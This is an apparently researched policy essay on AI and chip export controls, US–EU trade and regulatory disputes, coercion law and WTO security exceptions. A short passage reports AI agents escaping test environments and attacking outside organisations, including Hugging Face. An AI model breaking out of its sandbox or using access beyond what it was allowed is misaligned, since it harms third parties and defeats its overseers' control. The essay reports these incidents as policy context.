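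Europeans didn't have to give up GPS to use Galileo. In 2004 the EU and the United States agreed to make the two systems compatible, and an ordinary phone now uses both. A ministry could likewise use the best American model every day and keep a weaker one on its own servers. Some ministries already have downloaded Chinese models as a backup, but these bring security and censorship problems. Galileo is an encouraging precedent for a backup, but it doesn't suggest that Europe could build a rival to Mythos.

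### Whether any of the arguments justifies restricting allies

The complicity argument gives no reason to restrict an ally as a whole. It would justify refusing to supply AI to a police force that wanted it for persecution, whether in Portugal or Xinjiang, but not rationing chips to Portuguese universities.

The argument for keeping democracies ahead in AI counts against restricting allies' access. Amodei's proposed coalition would share chips freely among its members, and a democracy that can't get them contributes less to the common lead. An American official could still favour such restrictions to keep the United States ahead of everyone, including Denmark. But that official couldn't appeal to the difference between democracies and dictatorships, so Denmark would need some other reason to accept the result.

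The military argument is stronger, because it covers anyone likely to pass technology to a hostile state. A trader in a friendly country might resell chips to China, and an account in Lisbon might belong to Chinese intelligence. These risks justify checking buyers and users, but not sorting users by nationality, since a Chinese agent can also open an account in Ohio. The state-sponsored Chinese hackers that Anthropic detected in 2025 used its models through ordinary commercial accounts.

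A defender of the June order can make a strong case based on urgency and the limits of American law. Officials had a credible report of a weakness in Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with one of the world's best hacking tools, and they couldn't know at first how far the weakness went. A successful attack on a power grid would be much worse than losing access to a chatbot for a few weeks. The executive order of 2 June had set up only voluntary reviews, whereas export law let Commerce act the same day. On this view, the controls targeted foreigners because export law is about foreigners, not because anyone thought allied citizens were dangerous. Exempting those citizens would have required nationality checks that Anthropic couldn't perform. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, once there was a new safeguard.

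This justifies a short emergency pause fairly well, assuming officials honestly believed the report, but not the order in which they restored access. By 26 June they had had two weeks to consider the evidence and were approving organisations by name, which required no check on the nationality of millions of users. They could have put the British institute or ENISA on the same list as the American companies.

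## Trade and regulatory disputes between liberal partners

In August 2025, President Trump threatened higher tariffs and limits on American chip exports for countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies. The threat grew out of two longer disputes, over tariffs and over how the EU regulates those companies. His reason was commercial, whereas the US government gave a security reason when it cut allies off from Anthropic's best models in June 2026.

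### Tariffs and the 15% ceiling

On 27 July 2025, Trump and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, struck a trade deal at Turnberry in Scotland, under which the United States would cap its tariffs on most European goods at 15% and the EU would abolish its tariffs on American industrial goods. Šefčovič said in November 2026 that about €22 billion of EU exports still faced rates above the cap, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color.

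The US Supreme Court has since struck down the emergency tariffs that Trump was using when he made the deal. His administration is rebuilding them under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices. In July 2026 it imposed tariffs of 10% to 12.5% over forced labour. On 25 November it proposed more, on 14 economies that it accuses of having more factories than their markets need. Kelley Drye's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026) lists the rates:

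| Economy | Proposed rate | Rate if Washington is dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Japan, Switzerland | 15% | 20% |
| South Korea, Taiwan | 15% | 25% |
| China | 20% on most goods | 40% |

For the five partners, the 15% includes ordinary duties and the forced-labour tariff. If importers already pay 2% in ordinary duty and 10% under the forced-labour tariff on a German pump, the new tariff adds 3%. China's rate also includes the forced-labour tariff, but is added to older tariffs from Trump's first term. None of this is final, and a public hearing begins on 25 January 2027.

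The overcapacity argument looks partly like a legal justification for tariffs wanted for other reasons. A tariff meant to correct overcapacity should be higher for countries with more of it, but all five partners would pay the 15% they had already negotiated. Steptoe's *USTR Releases Its Preliminary Determination In Its Section 301 Structural Excess Capacity* (2026) observes that the proposal would roughly restore the tariffs that the court struck down. Šefčovič welcomed the promise to respect the ceiling but rejected the premise, saying that Europe was among the economies most exposed to other countries' overcapacity.

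The higher rates in the table give Washington leverage on other subjects too. It could raise the EU's tariff to 20% if it found that the EU had not kept its existing commitments. In the joint statement of August 2025, both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" but did not agree on which barriers are unjustified.

### What EU law requires of AI providers

American officials object mainly to two laws on platforms, and increasingly to a third on AI.

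**The Digital Services Act** regulates online platforms and search engines. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content. An AI provider has these duties only if its product works as a platform or search engine, which may be true of a chatbot that searches the web.

**The Digital Markets Act** bars the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, from using their position to shut out competitors, such as by ranking their own services above a rival's in search results. The act has no separate category for generative AI, so it mainly affects AI developers that are already gatekeepers, such as Google and Meta. Mondaq's *AI Tools Under The Antitrust Spotlight* describes the act's fixed rules as ill-suited to AI markets.

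**The AI Act** covers AI models directly. Developers of general-purpose models must generally document them and publish a summary of the training data. Those who develop the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents.

In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act. It later fined Google €2.95 billion under ordinary competition law, according to Kirkwood's *Reviewing European Antitrust Activity in 2025* (2026). Five of the seven gatekeepers it had named under the act by 2024 were American.

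That proportion doesn't establish discrimination, because most of the world's largest platforms are American. The other two gatekeepers were China's ByteDance and Amsterdam-based Booking.com, which has an American parent. EU enforcement can also help American companies. AFP's *EU warns Meta it must open up WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots* reports that in February 2026 the Commission told Meta it had to let rival AI chatbots back onto WhatsApp. Those rivals included OpenAI's ChatGPT. Still, a large fine is a real cost to the company that pays it, and the company can complain about it even if the rule is fair.

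### The cases of OpenAI and Anthropic

As of 5 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to do so as early as December, but the decision could slip to January. Officially, the Commission has only asked for information and is assessing the replies it received on 24 November.

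Both cases concern AI agents that escaped their test environments during the summer. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations after a testing partner mistakenly gave it real internet access. The Commission wants to know whether the incidents affected European organisations and how the companies have changed their risk assessments since, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*.

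The AI Act may not apply to such tests, because it exempts some research done before a product goes on sale. The Commission could argue that developers of the most capable models must also manage risks that arise during development. If it proved a breach, it could fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These would be poor examples of a trade barrier. Both companies disclosed the incidents themselves, and a French developer whose agent did the same would have the same duties. Washington would have a better argument if no European organisation turned out to be affected and the Commission still imposed a very large fine.

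### Chip access as a bargaining threat

On 25 August 2025, four days after the joint statement, Trump threatened to withhold American chips. In that statement, the EU had said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to work towards security rules like Washington's to keep the technology from leaking to hostile countries.

That November, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, offered to deal with steel and aluminium tariffs if the EU adopted a "balanced approach" to digital regulation, according to Schild's *US Coercion and EU Responses* (2025). Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, called this blackmail. In December the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Spotify as a possible target.

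There is no public sign that Washington has acted on its chip threat against the EU, but the threat damages the case for export controls even if it is never carried out. The arguments for denying AI to authoritarian states don't justify denying it to Belgium over the Commission's fine on Apple, which doesn't make a Belgian data centre any more likely to pass chips to China. If Washington would lift a restriction in return for a weaker platform law, the restriction isn't there for security, and allies will reasonably question the next one it describes as a security measure.

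### Distrust and the preference for European suppliers

European governments have begun to ask who owns their American suppliers and which foreign government can give those companies orders, as they already do with Chinese suppliers.

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the order against Anthropic's models, the European Commission proposed a Technological Sovereignty Package covering chips, cloud computing, AI and open-source software. According to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026), the Commission sees an unacceptable risk in Europe's dependence on foreign providers for over 80% of its digital products, services and infrastructure.

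A proposed law on public contracts, published on 9 September, goes further. Public buyers would have to assess the risks posed by a bidder's ownership and exposure to foreign law, according to Legal 500's *EU Public Procurement Is Changing* (2026). They could also prefer European bidders, and the Commission could make this preference compulsory for some contracts. Companies from countries with procurement agreements with the EU would have some protection, but it would depend on the contract, so an American or Japanese supplier could qualify for one tender and not for the next. An EU subsidiary might not qualify if its parent is foreign.

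The check on foreign law is sensible for a hospital that can't risk losing its AI system overnight, the way Anthropic's customers lost theirs. The preference for European bidders is much cruder. Japan hasn't cut anyone off from an AI model, but a Japanese bidder could lose a contract under a policy motivated in good part by distrust of the US government. Parliament and the national governments still have to agree on the law, and it would probably not apply before 2029.

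### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU's main legal tool against economic coercion is the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a regulation in force since December 2023. The European Parliament's *MEPs adopt new trade tool to defend EU from economic blackmail* attributes it partly to American pressure during Trump's first term and partly to confrontations with China. As examples of the American pressure, Schild cites Congress's sanctions on companies building Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia to Germany, and Trump's threat to impose tariffs on France over a digital tax.

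Under Article 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), economic coercion has three elements:

- a country outside the EU applies, or threatens to apply, a measure affecting trade or investment;
- it does so to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act;
- it thereby interferes in their "legitimate sovereign choices".

The Commission and the Council, where national governments vote, must also consider how severe the pressure is, whether it is part of a pattern, and how far it intrudes on sovereignty. They must ask whether the other country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern, and whether it first tried in good faith to settle the matter.

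The procedure is slow:

1. The Commission examines the measure, normally within four months.
2. The Council decides whether it is coercion, normally within ten weeks. This takes a qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 member states with 65% of the EU's population.
3. The Commission asks the other country to stop and offers talks. It normally has up to six months to judge whether a response is necessary.
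4. The Commission submits countermeasures to a committee of member states. Once adopted, they normally take effect within three months.

If every stage took its normal maximum, about 15 months would pass before the EU did anything that hurt.

Besides imposing tariffs, the EU could exclude American companies from public contracts or restrict their services, investments, intellectual property rights, and access to European capital markets. The response must not exceed the harm that prompted it.

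The list also covers export restrictions, expressly including those on goods under export control. The EU could therefore, in principle, withhold ASML's EUV machines from American chip factories. This may be Europe's strongest threat, since no other company makes the machines, but carrying it out would hurt ASML and reduce the supply of chips that Europe's own AI plans depend on.

*Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 paper from the European trade policy institute GTPO, blames the Council vote for the EU's reluctance to use the instrument. It counts 27 episodes of coercion against member states since 2016. The broadest directly affected seven states, fewer than half the 15 needed to pass the vote, so the victims always depend on governments that have little to gain from a dispute. GTPO would let the Commission decide whether coercion has occurred and have governments vote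 only on countermeasures. This division is sensible, although a government that fears retaliation would probably object to the Commission's finding as well.

### The Greenland episode

In January 2026, Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries, six of them EU members, because they resisted an American takeover of Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark. The tariffs would have started at 10% on 1 February and risen to 25% on 1 June.

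*The end of the Turnberry truce* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel written while the threat stood, said it was hard to think of a clearer case of coercion. Washington meant the tariffs to change European policy on a question of territory, and it had no recognised claim to the island. Bruegel urged the EU to start the anti-coercion procedure and revive the tariffs on €95 billion of American goods that it had suspended after the Turnberry deal. The European Parliament retaliated in a small way by stalling the law that would abolish EU tariffs on American industrial goods.

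Trump dropped the threat on 21 January, saying he had reached the framework of a deal with NATO's secretary general. The EU had not started the procedure. Supporters of the instrument can argue that talk of using it helped, but financial markets had also fallen sharply, and nobody outside the White House can say which mattered more. It is fairly clear that the procedure could not have produced countermeasures in the two weeks between the threat and the first planned tariff.

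### Whether the MATCH Act is coercion

On its face, the MATCH Act fits Article 2 well. It is a measure affecting trade, its declared purpose is to make allies adopt matching export controls, and EU law leaves export licensing choices largely to member states.

Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, told EU ministers on 30 November that the bill came from Congress, according to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in dispute with US over ASML equipment maker*. The bill's origin in Congress doesn't help Washington legally, because an act of any state organ, including a legislature, counts as the state's own. However, a bill that Congress may still change is arguably not yet a credible threat by the United States, whereas a signed law with a deadline would be.

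The greatest uncertainty is whether the security aim makes the measure legitimate. The European Union's explanatory text lists international peace and security among the concerns that can make a measure legitimate, and Šefčovič says that the EU shares the American aim. The United States can also point to years of negotiation with the Dutch and to the months the bill sets aside for more talks, both of which count against a finding of coercion. The Dutch can answer that talks are not in good faith if only one outcome can prevent the penalty.

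It is also unclear how much the bill intrudes on Dutch sovereignty, because setting conditions on American components intrudes much less than controlling a whole machine.

A similar American bill, which the Senate passed in August 2026, would allow tariffs of up to 100% on some countries that buy Russian oil and gas. Ivo Hlaváček, a former Slovak ambassador, writes in an article for CEPA that cutting Russia's war revenue is clearly a legitimate aim, but that allies who share an aim still have the right to choose their own means. He wants the Commission to publish rules for pressure from allies, requiring consultation before any formal step.

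The MATCH Act would probably meet the basic definition once it became law, but the Council could reasonably decide either way. The votes are also uncertain. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at the November meeting, and UA.News adds Ireland. That makes seven states including the Netherlands, but supporting a complaint is much easier than voting for a trade war. Poland's deputy minister urged the two sides to cooperate on China instead of threatening each other.

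European countermeasures could also come too late. If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027 and the Commission began its examination that day, the normal time limits would give the EU until about April 2028 to impose them, while American controls could begin between May and October 2027. The EU can act faster, and if the coercion is still only a threat, it can prepare measures that take effect the day the threat is carried out, but it would have to start almost at once.

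Metro's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026) reports that Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told parliament the EU should quickly examine how to protect itself from the law's effects. One possibility is the EU's 1996 blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. The statute did little to keep those companies in Iran after 2018, because they feared losing the American market more than penalties for breaking the statute. ASML would be in an even worse position because it also needs American parts.

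For now, neither Sjoerdsma nor Šefčovič will say what the EU would do. According to Omroep Brabant's *EU steunt Nederland in strijd tegen Amerikaanse 'Anti-ASML-wet'*, the EU has ways to retaliate but does not want escalation.

### Whether these quarrels are routine

One view is that today's trade disputes between allies, though heated, do little harm to cooperation against common threats, because allies have long fought over trade. From 2004 to 2021, the United States and the EU were in a legal dispute over subsidies to Boeing and Airbus and put tariffs on billions of dollars of each other's goods, while NATO continued to operate.

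There is good recent evidence that liberal partners keep cooperating during these disputes. The Netherlands joined the American-led Pax Silica group in the same month that its ministers were lobbying Congress against the MATCH Act. The EU joined while Washington was still blocking Europeans from using Anthropic's best models. In July, only weeks after the cut-off, American and British government institutes jointly tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3. The November tariff proposal keeps to the 15% ceiling.

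But some of this cooperation may reflect dependence more than trust. A country that needs American chips has a reason to join an American group even if it feels badly treated. Despite these successes, allies might have agreed to more, such as a common control list, if they had not quarreled.

The Turnberry deal is the best evidence against the routine view. According to Schild, the United States threatened to reduce military support for Ukraine to win trade concessions. Sabine Weyand, the EU's senior trade official, said afterwards that "these were not negotiations", and that the EU had been under great pressure to stabilise relations, especially over security guarantees. In the Boeing dispute, by contrast, no one tied Europe's protection to a better deal on aircraft.

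The view that these disputes are routine is right about most of the tariffs and probably about the fines, but not about disputes in which one partner uses the other's dependence on its weapons or chips to win an unrelated argument. Security cooperation has continued through those disputes too, but the stronger partner can now demand concessions in return for it, which gives the weaker partner a reason to need it less.

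### How disputes with China differ

| | EU and United States | EU and China |
|---|---|---|
| What the EU fears | Losing control of its own laws and exports; losing American chips, models or military protection | Losing rare earths or basic chips; factory closures caused by cheap imports |
| What the other side fears | Fines and lost sales for its technology companies; allied sales that undercut its controls on China | Losing Western chipmaking tools and the European market |
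| What the EU can do | Negotiate, support cases in American courts, buy European, use the Anti-Coercion Instrument | Negotiate, restrict imports, find other suppliers, use the Anti-Coercion Instrument |
| What the other side can do | Raise tariffs, restrict technology, reduce military support | Withhold minerals and chips, punish individual companies |

The EU's fears about China come from experience. According to Antena 3's *Bruxelles-ul pregătește un instrument împotriva dependenței de China*, in 2025 Beijing blocked rare earth exports during its trade war with Washington and, during the dispute over Nexperia, cut off chips that European carmakers needed.

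On 9 December 2026 the Commission plans to present DiversifyEU, a package meant to make companies less dependent on any single supplier country. One proposal is a levy that would apply once imports from one country passed a set threshold, according to Hindustan Times' *Diversifying supply chains is hard*. A related tool, READI, would let the EU exclude a country from parts of its market as soon as that country used export restrictions as a weapon. The Commission is also preparing a mechanism to help member states that suffer retaliation, which addresses GTPO's complaint that a few states bear most of the cost.

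Luisa Santos of BusinessEurope, which represents European employers, points out that companies can't diversify their rare earth suppliers while China dominates both mining and processing. A levy would raise these companies' costs even though they have no alternative supplier.

The planned retaliation tool isn't formally aimed at any country, according to Global Times' *EU reportedly nears new trade tool to restrict market access*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Depending on the final wording, an American cut-off of chips or models could also trigger it, but the EU would be much more reluctant to use it against the United States. Schild argues that Europe's reliance on the United States for defence gives Washington "escalation dominance", meaning that it can hurt Europe more than Europe can hurt it at every stage of a conflict. China has no comparable hold over European security, though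 its minerals give it strong leverage over European industry.

Europeans have remedies against Washington that they lack against Beijing, since no Chinese court will strike down Xi Jinping's restrictions on rare earths. American importers and states challenged Trump's emergency tariffs in court and won, and an Anthropic customer has sued over the June order. European governments can also lobby Congress openly, as the Dutch have done for months. These remedies are slow, and the administration has already found another legal basis for its tariffs, but they give allies some hope of changing a policy without retaliating.

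Sjoerdsma told parliament that, based on his talks with Chinese ministers, he didn't expect China to retaliate against the Netherlands if the MATCH Act passed, because Beijing understood that the decision was Washington's. If he is right, a control that the Netherlands visibly resisted would do it less harm in China than one it adopted voluntarily. That gives the Dutch government a reason to keep objecting in public, even to restrictions it could accept.

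## Telling a security measure from protectionism

On 23 November 2026 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told American diplomats to object to the EU's planned cloud computing rules for public bodies. The Commission presents the rules as protecting public order, but Rubio argued that they effectively shut American companies out of sensitive projects, according to Biometric Update's *US defense of CLOUD Act puts digital ID procurement in focus*. Beijing makes a similar complaint about American chip controls. Outsiders who can't know a minister's motives can still check a measure against trade law and the government's stated reason for it.

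### The ban on export restrictions and its exception

Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the World Trade Organization's basic treaty on goods, generally allows members to tax exports but not to ban them, cap them or require a licence that officials can refuse. The United States, the EU and Japan used this article to challenge China's export quotas on rare earths. China lost its final appeal in 2014 and dropped the quotas within months.

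An American licence requirement for AI chips bound for Shanghai is hard to square with Article XI. The natural defence is Article XXI(b), which lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". As Johnson, in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*, points out, the action must also fall into one of three classes:

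- it relates to nuclear materials;
- it relates to trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment;
- the member takes it in time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

The drafters wanted to cover real security interests without letting governments protect their industries "under every conceivable circumstance", as quoted by the trade law centre tralac. The difficulty is that the phrase "which it considers" can be read in two ways. If it applies to the whole clause, a government only has to say that its security is at stake, but if it applies only to what is necessary, a panel can still check whether there is an emergency.

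### How panels have read the exception

In 2019, a WTO panel ruled for the first time on whether national security justified a trade restriction. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory, for instance by requiring lorries and trains bound for Kazakhstan to enter from Belarus. Ukraine complained, and Russia replied that it alone could judge what its security required. The panel rejected that argument but still ruled for Russia after applying a three-part test.

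The panel first asked whether there was an emergency, which it treated as a matter of objective fact. Armed conflict or a period of heightened tension or crisis would qualify, but political or economic differences would not be enough. Next, it asked whether Russia had identified its security interests in good faith. Finally, it asked whether the restrictions met a "minimum requirement of plausibility" as protection for those interests, as quoted in International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Russia* (2019). Once a measure meets that requirement, the government alone decides whether it is necessary.

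The panel's test is a low bar, because Russia could pass it even if it also wanted to punish Ukraine for its trade agreement with the EU. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021), in *Separating the political from the economic*, try to distinguish Russia's security claims from the economic considerations behind the restrictions.

The United States did worse in December 2022, when panels ruled in favour of China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey over the tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium that it had imposed in 2018 on security grounds. In China's case, the panel found that the United States had not acted in time of war or another international emergency, Third World Network reports. The security claim also looked weak because, according to Johnson, the Biden administration later used the tariffs to get the EU and other partners to accept quotas on their exports.

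The chip controls would be a closer case than steel. Washington's relations with Beijing are much nearer to "heightened tension" than its relations with Oslo, but the United States and China are not fighting. The clause on military supplies could cover a chip for an army contractor, but it could cover one for an online shop only if a panel accepted the American view that Chinese companies share their technology with the army.

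### Why the law constrains so little

The US government holds that the WTO cannot review questions of national security. Responding to the steel rulings, the Office of the US Trade Representative said this had been the US position for over 70 years (USTR 2022). A serious argument for it is that three trade specialists in Geneva can't evaluate secret intelligence, and no government will give up a measure it considers vital because they object. But if each member is the only judge of its own security claims, any member can escape any obligation by citing security.

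This disagreement has little practical effect at present, because a government that loses can stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body. That body needs three members to hear a case and has had none since 2020, because the United States has blocked appointments. Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* lists the American complaints, which include missed deadlines and the treatment of earlier decisions as binding. The United States appealed the steel rulings, which put them on hold indefinitely, according to *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports*. China also appealed after losing a case over its retaliation against the steel tariffs. CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* describes that ruling as the first American win in the series.

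China's complaint about the chip controls, case DS615, hasn't reached even that stage. Beijing requested consultations on 12 December 2022, three days after the steel rulings, calling legal action necessary to defend its legitimate interests, according to Inquirer's *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*. It claimed that the controls breach Article XI and WTO agreements on services, investment and intellectual property. It could have asked for a panel two months later, but USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the case as pending and records no panel. Beijing may see little point in winning a ruling that Washington would appeal to a body with no members to hear it. It may also not want a strict reading of Article XXI that others could use against its own export controls.

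The law has more force between China and American allies than between China and the United States. The EU, Japan and China have joined a substitute appeals arrangement, so a Chinese complaint about Dutch or Japanese export controls on chipmaking machines could end in a binding ruling. The United States has not joined. The Netherlands and Japan, which were slower to restrict exports, are therefore more exposed to a lawsuit than the United States, which pressed them to do it.

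### Four tests

Since courts seldom settle these disputes, an outsider needs other ways to judge them. Four questions are useful.

1. **Does the government name a threat?** It should identify who could do what harm with the product. Others can examine the claim that the Chinese army could use certain chips to design weapons. They can do much less with a general appeal to "economic security".
2. **Does the measure fit the threat?** It should cover what could cause the harm and not much else.
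3. **Does it treat like cases alike?** Suppliers or buyers that pose the same risk should face the same rule, including companies from the government's own country.
4. **Is there a price at which the government lifts it?** If Malaysia gets chip licences by inspecting its data centres more strictly, it has reduced the danger. If it gets them by buying American soybeans, the danger is unchanged and the restriction was for sale.

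The last distinction isn't always clear. When the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025 as part of a deal over rare earths, it gave up one security measure to serve another security interest, since US weapons are made with those metals.

The table gives a verdict on five measures as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Named threat | Fit | Like cases alike | No price |
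|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch ban on EUV machines for China | Yes | Good | Yes | Passes |
| Licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China | Yes | Partial | Partly | Fails |
| MATCH Act | Yes | Partial | Mostly | Passes so far |
| US federal ban on DeepSeek | Yes | Good for the app, poor for local copies | No | Passes |
| EU cloud proposal | Yes | Good for the security levels, poor for the bonus points | Partly | Partly passes |

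### The ban on EUV machines

The Dutch ban on exporting EUV machines to China is the most convincing as a security measure. The export rules name no country, but the defence ministry warned in a 2020 memo that a NATO member might one day face advanced weapons made with Dutch help. The ban is well targeted because only makers of the most advanced chips need EUV machines, while a factory that makes chips for cars can do without them. It also applies to South Korean-owned factories in China, so it depends on where the machine would be rather than on whose competitor would own it. The Dutch government has kept the ban since 2019, through several rounds of trade disputes.

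Protectionism would also be an odd explanation, because the ban costs ASML sales and the Netherlands has no maker of cutting-edge chips that could gain from China's difficulties. Restrictions on foreign products deserve more suspicion at the start than export restrictions, because they usually help some companies at home, while export restrictions usually hurt them.

### Nvidia's sales to China

In August 2025 Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling certain weaker chips to China, in return for export licences. President Trump said he had first asked for 20%. In December he allowed sales of the stronger H200 in exchange for a 25% share.

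The second arrangement is a tariff. The chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, enter the United States for independent testing before they go to China, and the importer pays 25% of their value at the border, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. The chips probably take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Washington approved sales of H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing then required import licences. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), it approved the first deliveries in August 2026, but most of each company's allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 were held in Hong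 Kong pending permission.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of the H200 and related licensed products in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that on 17 November the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason. US policy still allows licences, but Nvidia has left these sales out of its forecast.

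Several of the licence conditions, such as the screening of remote users, address a danger. The 25% charge does not, because paying it does not change how dangerous the chips are. If they are harmless, there is no security reason to charge for the sale.

Jeffrey Kessler, the export control chief, has made the administration's better argument, that controlled sales strengthen the American technology industry. That may be true, but it supports selling with or without the tariff. A government may also tax a sale it has independently judged to be safe, but the tax gives it a reason to reach that judgement. If the tariff applied to all $2.4 billion at the full sale price, it would have raised $600 million in three months.

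Failing this test shows that the present government is willing to trade part of the restriction for money. It doesn't show that the original ban, which American chipmakers opposed, was protectionist.

### The MATCH Act and the ban on DeepSeek

The MATCH Act identifies a threat, China's ability to make advanced chips for military use, but its restrictions only partly match that threat. They would normally also keep listed machines out of factories that make chips for washing machines.

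The bill's sponsors invite suspicion by promising American toolmakers a level playing field. Equal treatment is a commercial aim, but the third test also requires it. A purely protectionist bill would restrict ASML and leave Applied Materials free to sell. This bill would hold allied companies to limits that American companies mostly face already, and the toolmakers' own trade association has asked senators to reconsider it. Congress could also have equalized the rules by loosening the American ones, which would have pleased the companies more. Its preference for tightening everyone's rules suggests that security is the stronger motive.

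The bill passes the fourth test as written, because an ally ends the American controls by adopting matching ones, which serves the stated purpose. Enforcement could change that. If President Trump offered the Dutch prime minister leniency in exchange for weaker European rules on American technology companies, he would be using the controls like a tariff, to win a concession unrelated to that purpose.

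The federal ban on DeepSeek responds to a clear threat, since Beijing can compel the company to hand over officials' data. The ban makes sense for the company's app, but much less for a copy of its model running on a server in Virginia. Its main failing is that it treats similar cases differently. The order names only DeepSeek, while a federal website was free to use a model from Alibaba, which is subject to the same Chinese laws.

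That inconsistency looks more like carelessness than protectionism. Federal agencies were never likely to be a large market for DeepSeek, so American developers gain little from its exclusion. A ban on private companies' use of Chinese models would be more suspect, because OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly lobbied for restrictions and would gain some of the Chinese developers' customers.

### European rules for buying cloud and AI services

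The EU measure that Rubio attacked is the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which was proposed in June and also covers AI systems running on remote servers. It would sort cloud services into four levels and specify which level public bodies need. *Cloud*, an article in the German Digital Magazin, gives the Commission's estimates of how much government data belongs at each level. About 70% needs only the first, which requires storage in European data centres. Another 20% needs the second, which requires that no foreign state be able to switch the service off. Another 9% needs the third, which requires a provider based and controlled in the EU, with European staff. The remaining data, about 1%, needs the fourth and strictest level.

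The threat is specific. Three American companies hold over 70% of the European cloud market, and a US law, the CLOUD Act, can oblige them to disclose data they store abroad. They could also have to cut off a customer. Nine days after the Commission published its proposal, Washington's order led Anthropic to suspend its best models. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* describes this as a concrete demonstration of Europe's dependence.

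There is no public evidence that American officials have misused this power over European public services. The Dutch government blocked the American company Kyndryl from buying a firm that supports the national login system because of what could happen. The case against DeepSeek's app also rests on what a foreign government could compel. Rubio can reply that American companies can fight an order in court and Chinese ones can't. That is a real difference in degree, but a court challenge doesn't help a hospital if its system goes down before the judges rule.

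The charge that the proposal shuts American companies out is exaggerated. On the Commission's figures, about 90% of government data would sit at the two levels that don't require European control. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Warso and Irion, 2026) argues that the measure is more likely to preserve the status quo than to reduce dependence, because the second level leaves room for American cloud giants and the assessment ignores hardware. If this is right, the proposal is a rather weak security measure and an even weaker protectionist one.

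Its treatment of friendly countries is harder to defend. The trade body techUK says British companies would find the third level very difficult, if not impossible, to reach, and the fourth effectively closed, according to ITPro's *New EU cloud sovereignty laws could lock British firms out*. Britain hasn't cut any European off from an AI model. Under Article 18, the Commission could remedy this by recognising a country, whose companies may then qualify for the third level. Four of the six conditions for recognition concern data protection and whether the country could reach the data, interrupt the service or withhold the latest technology. The other two require it to open its own cloud market and its public contracts to European companies.

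Under the last two conditions, a country must give something in return for admission. That alone isn't enough, because it must meet the security conditions too. But a perfectly safe country that favours its own suppliers would still be excluded, even though its procurement policy doesn't affect whether a Belgian ministry's data is secure.

The part of the proposal that is most openly industrial policy is a bonus for "European added value" in tenders for innovative cloud and AI services. The Commission suggests that it count for at most 15 of 120 points and insists that it should not be decisive, but it could decide a close contest. For example, an American company that scores 90 of the other 105 points and gets no bonus would lose by 95 to 90 to a European company that scores 80 and gets the full bonus. The proposal's financial statement also lists a larger market share for European providers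 by 2035 as a separate aim, alongside the protection of public order.

Industry has also attacked the cost. A study by the think tank ECIPE puts it at €115 billion over ten years, against the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion, according to ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims*. A trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta paid for the study, and up to €80 billion of the total comes from assumed effects on private buyers. A high cost may be a reason to reject the rules, but it doesn't show whether they are protectionist, since genuine security measures can also be expensive. The proposal lets a public body ignore the levels if complying would be disproportionately expensive.

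The Commission relies on an exception for public order in the WTO's procurement agreement. Unlike Article XXI as the United States reads it, that exception has conditions a panel can examine, including a ban on any "disguised restriction on international trade". The text of the Cloud and AI Development Act may still change, since neither the Parliament nor the member states have settled their positions. Two members of the European Parliament presented a draft report on 11 November that calls for more consistent standards across the EU, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026).

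### The objection that motives are always mixed

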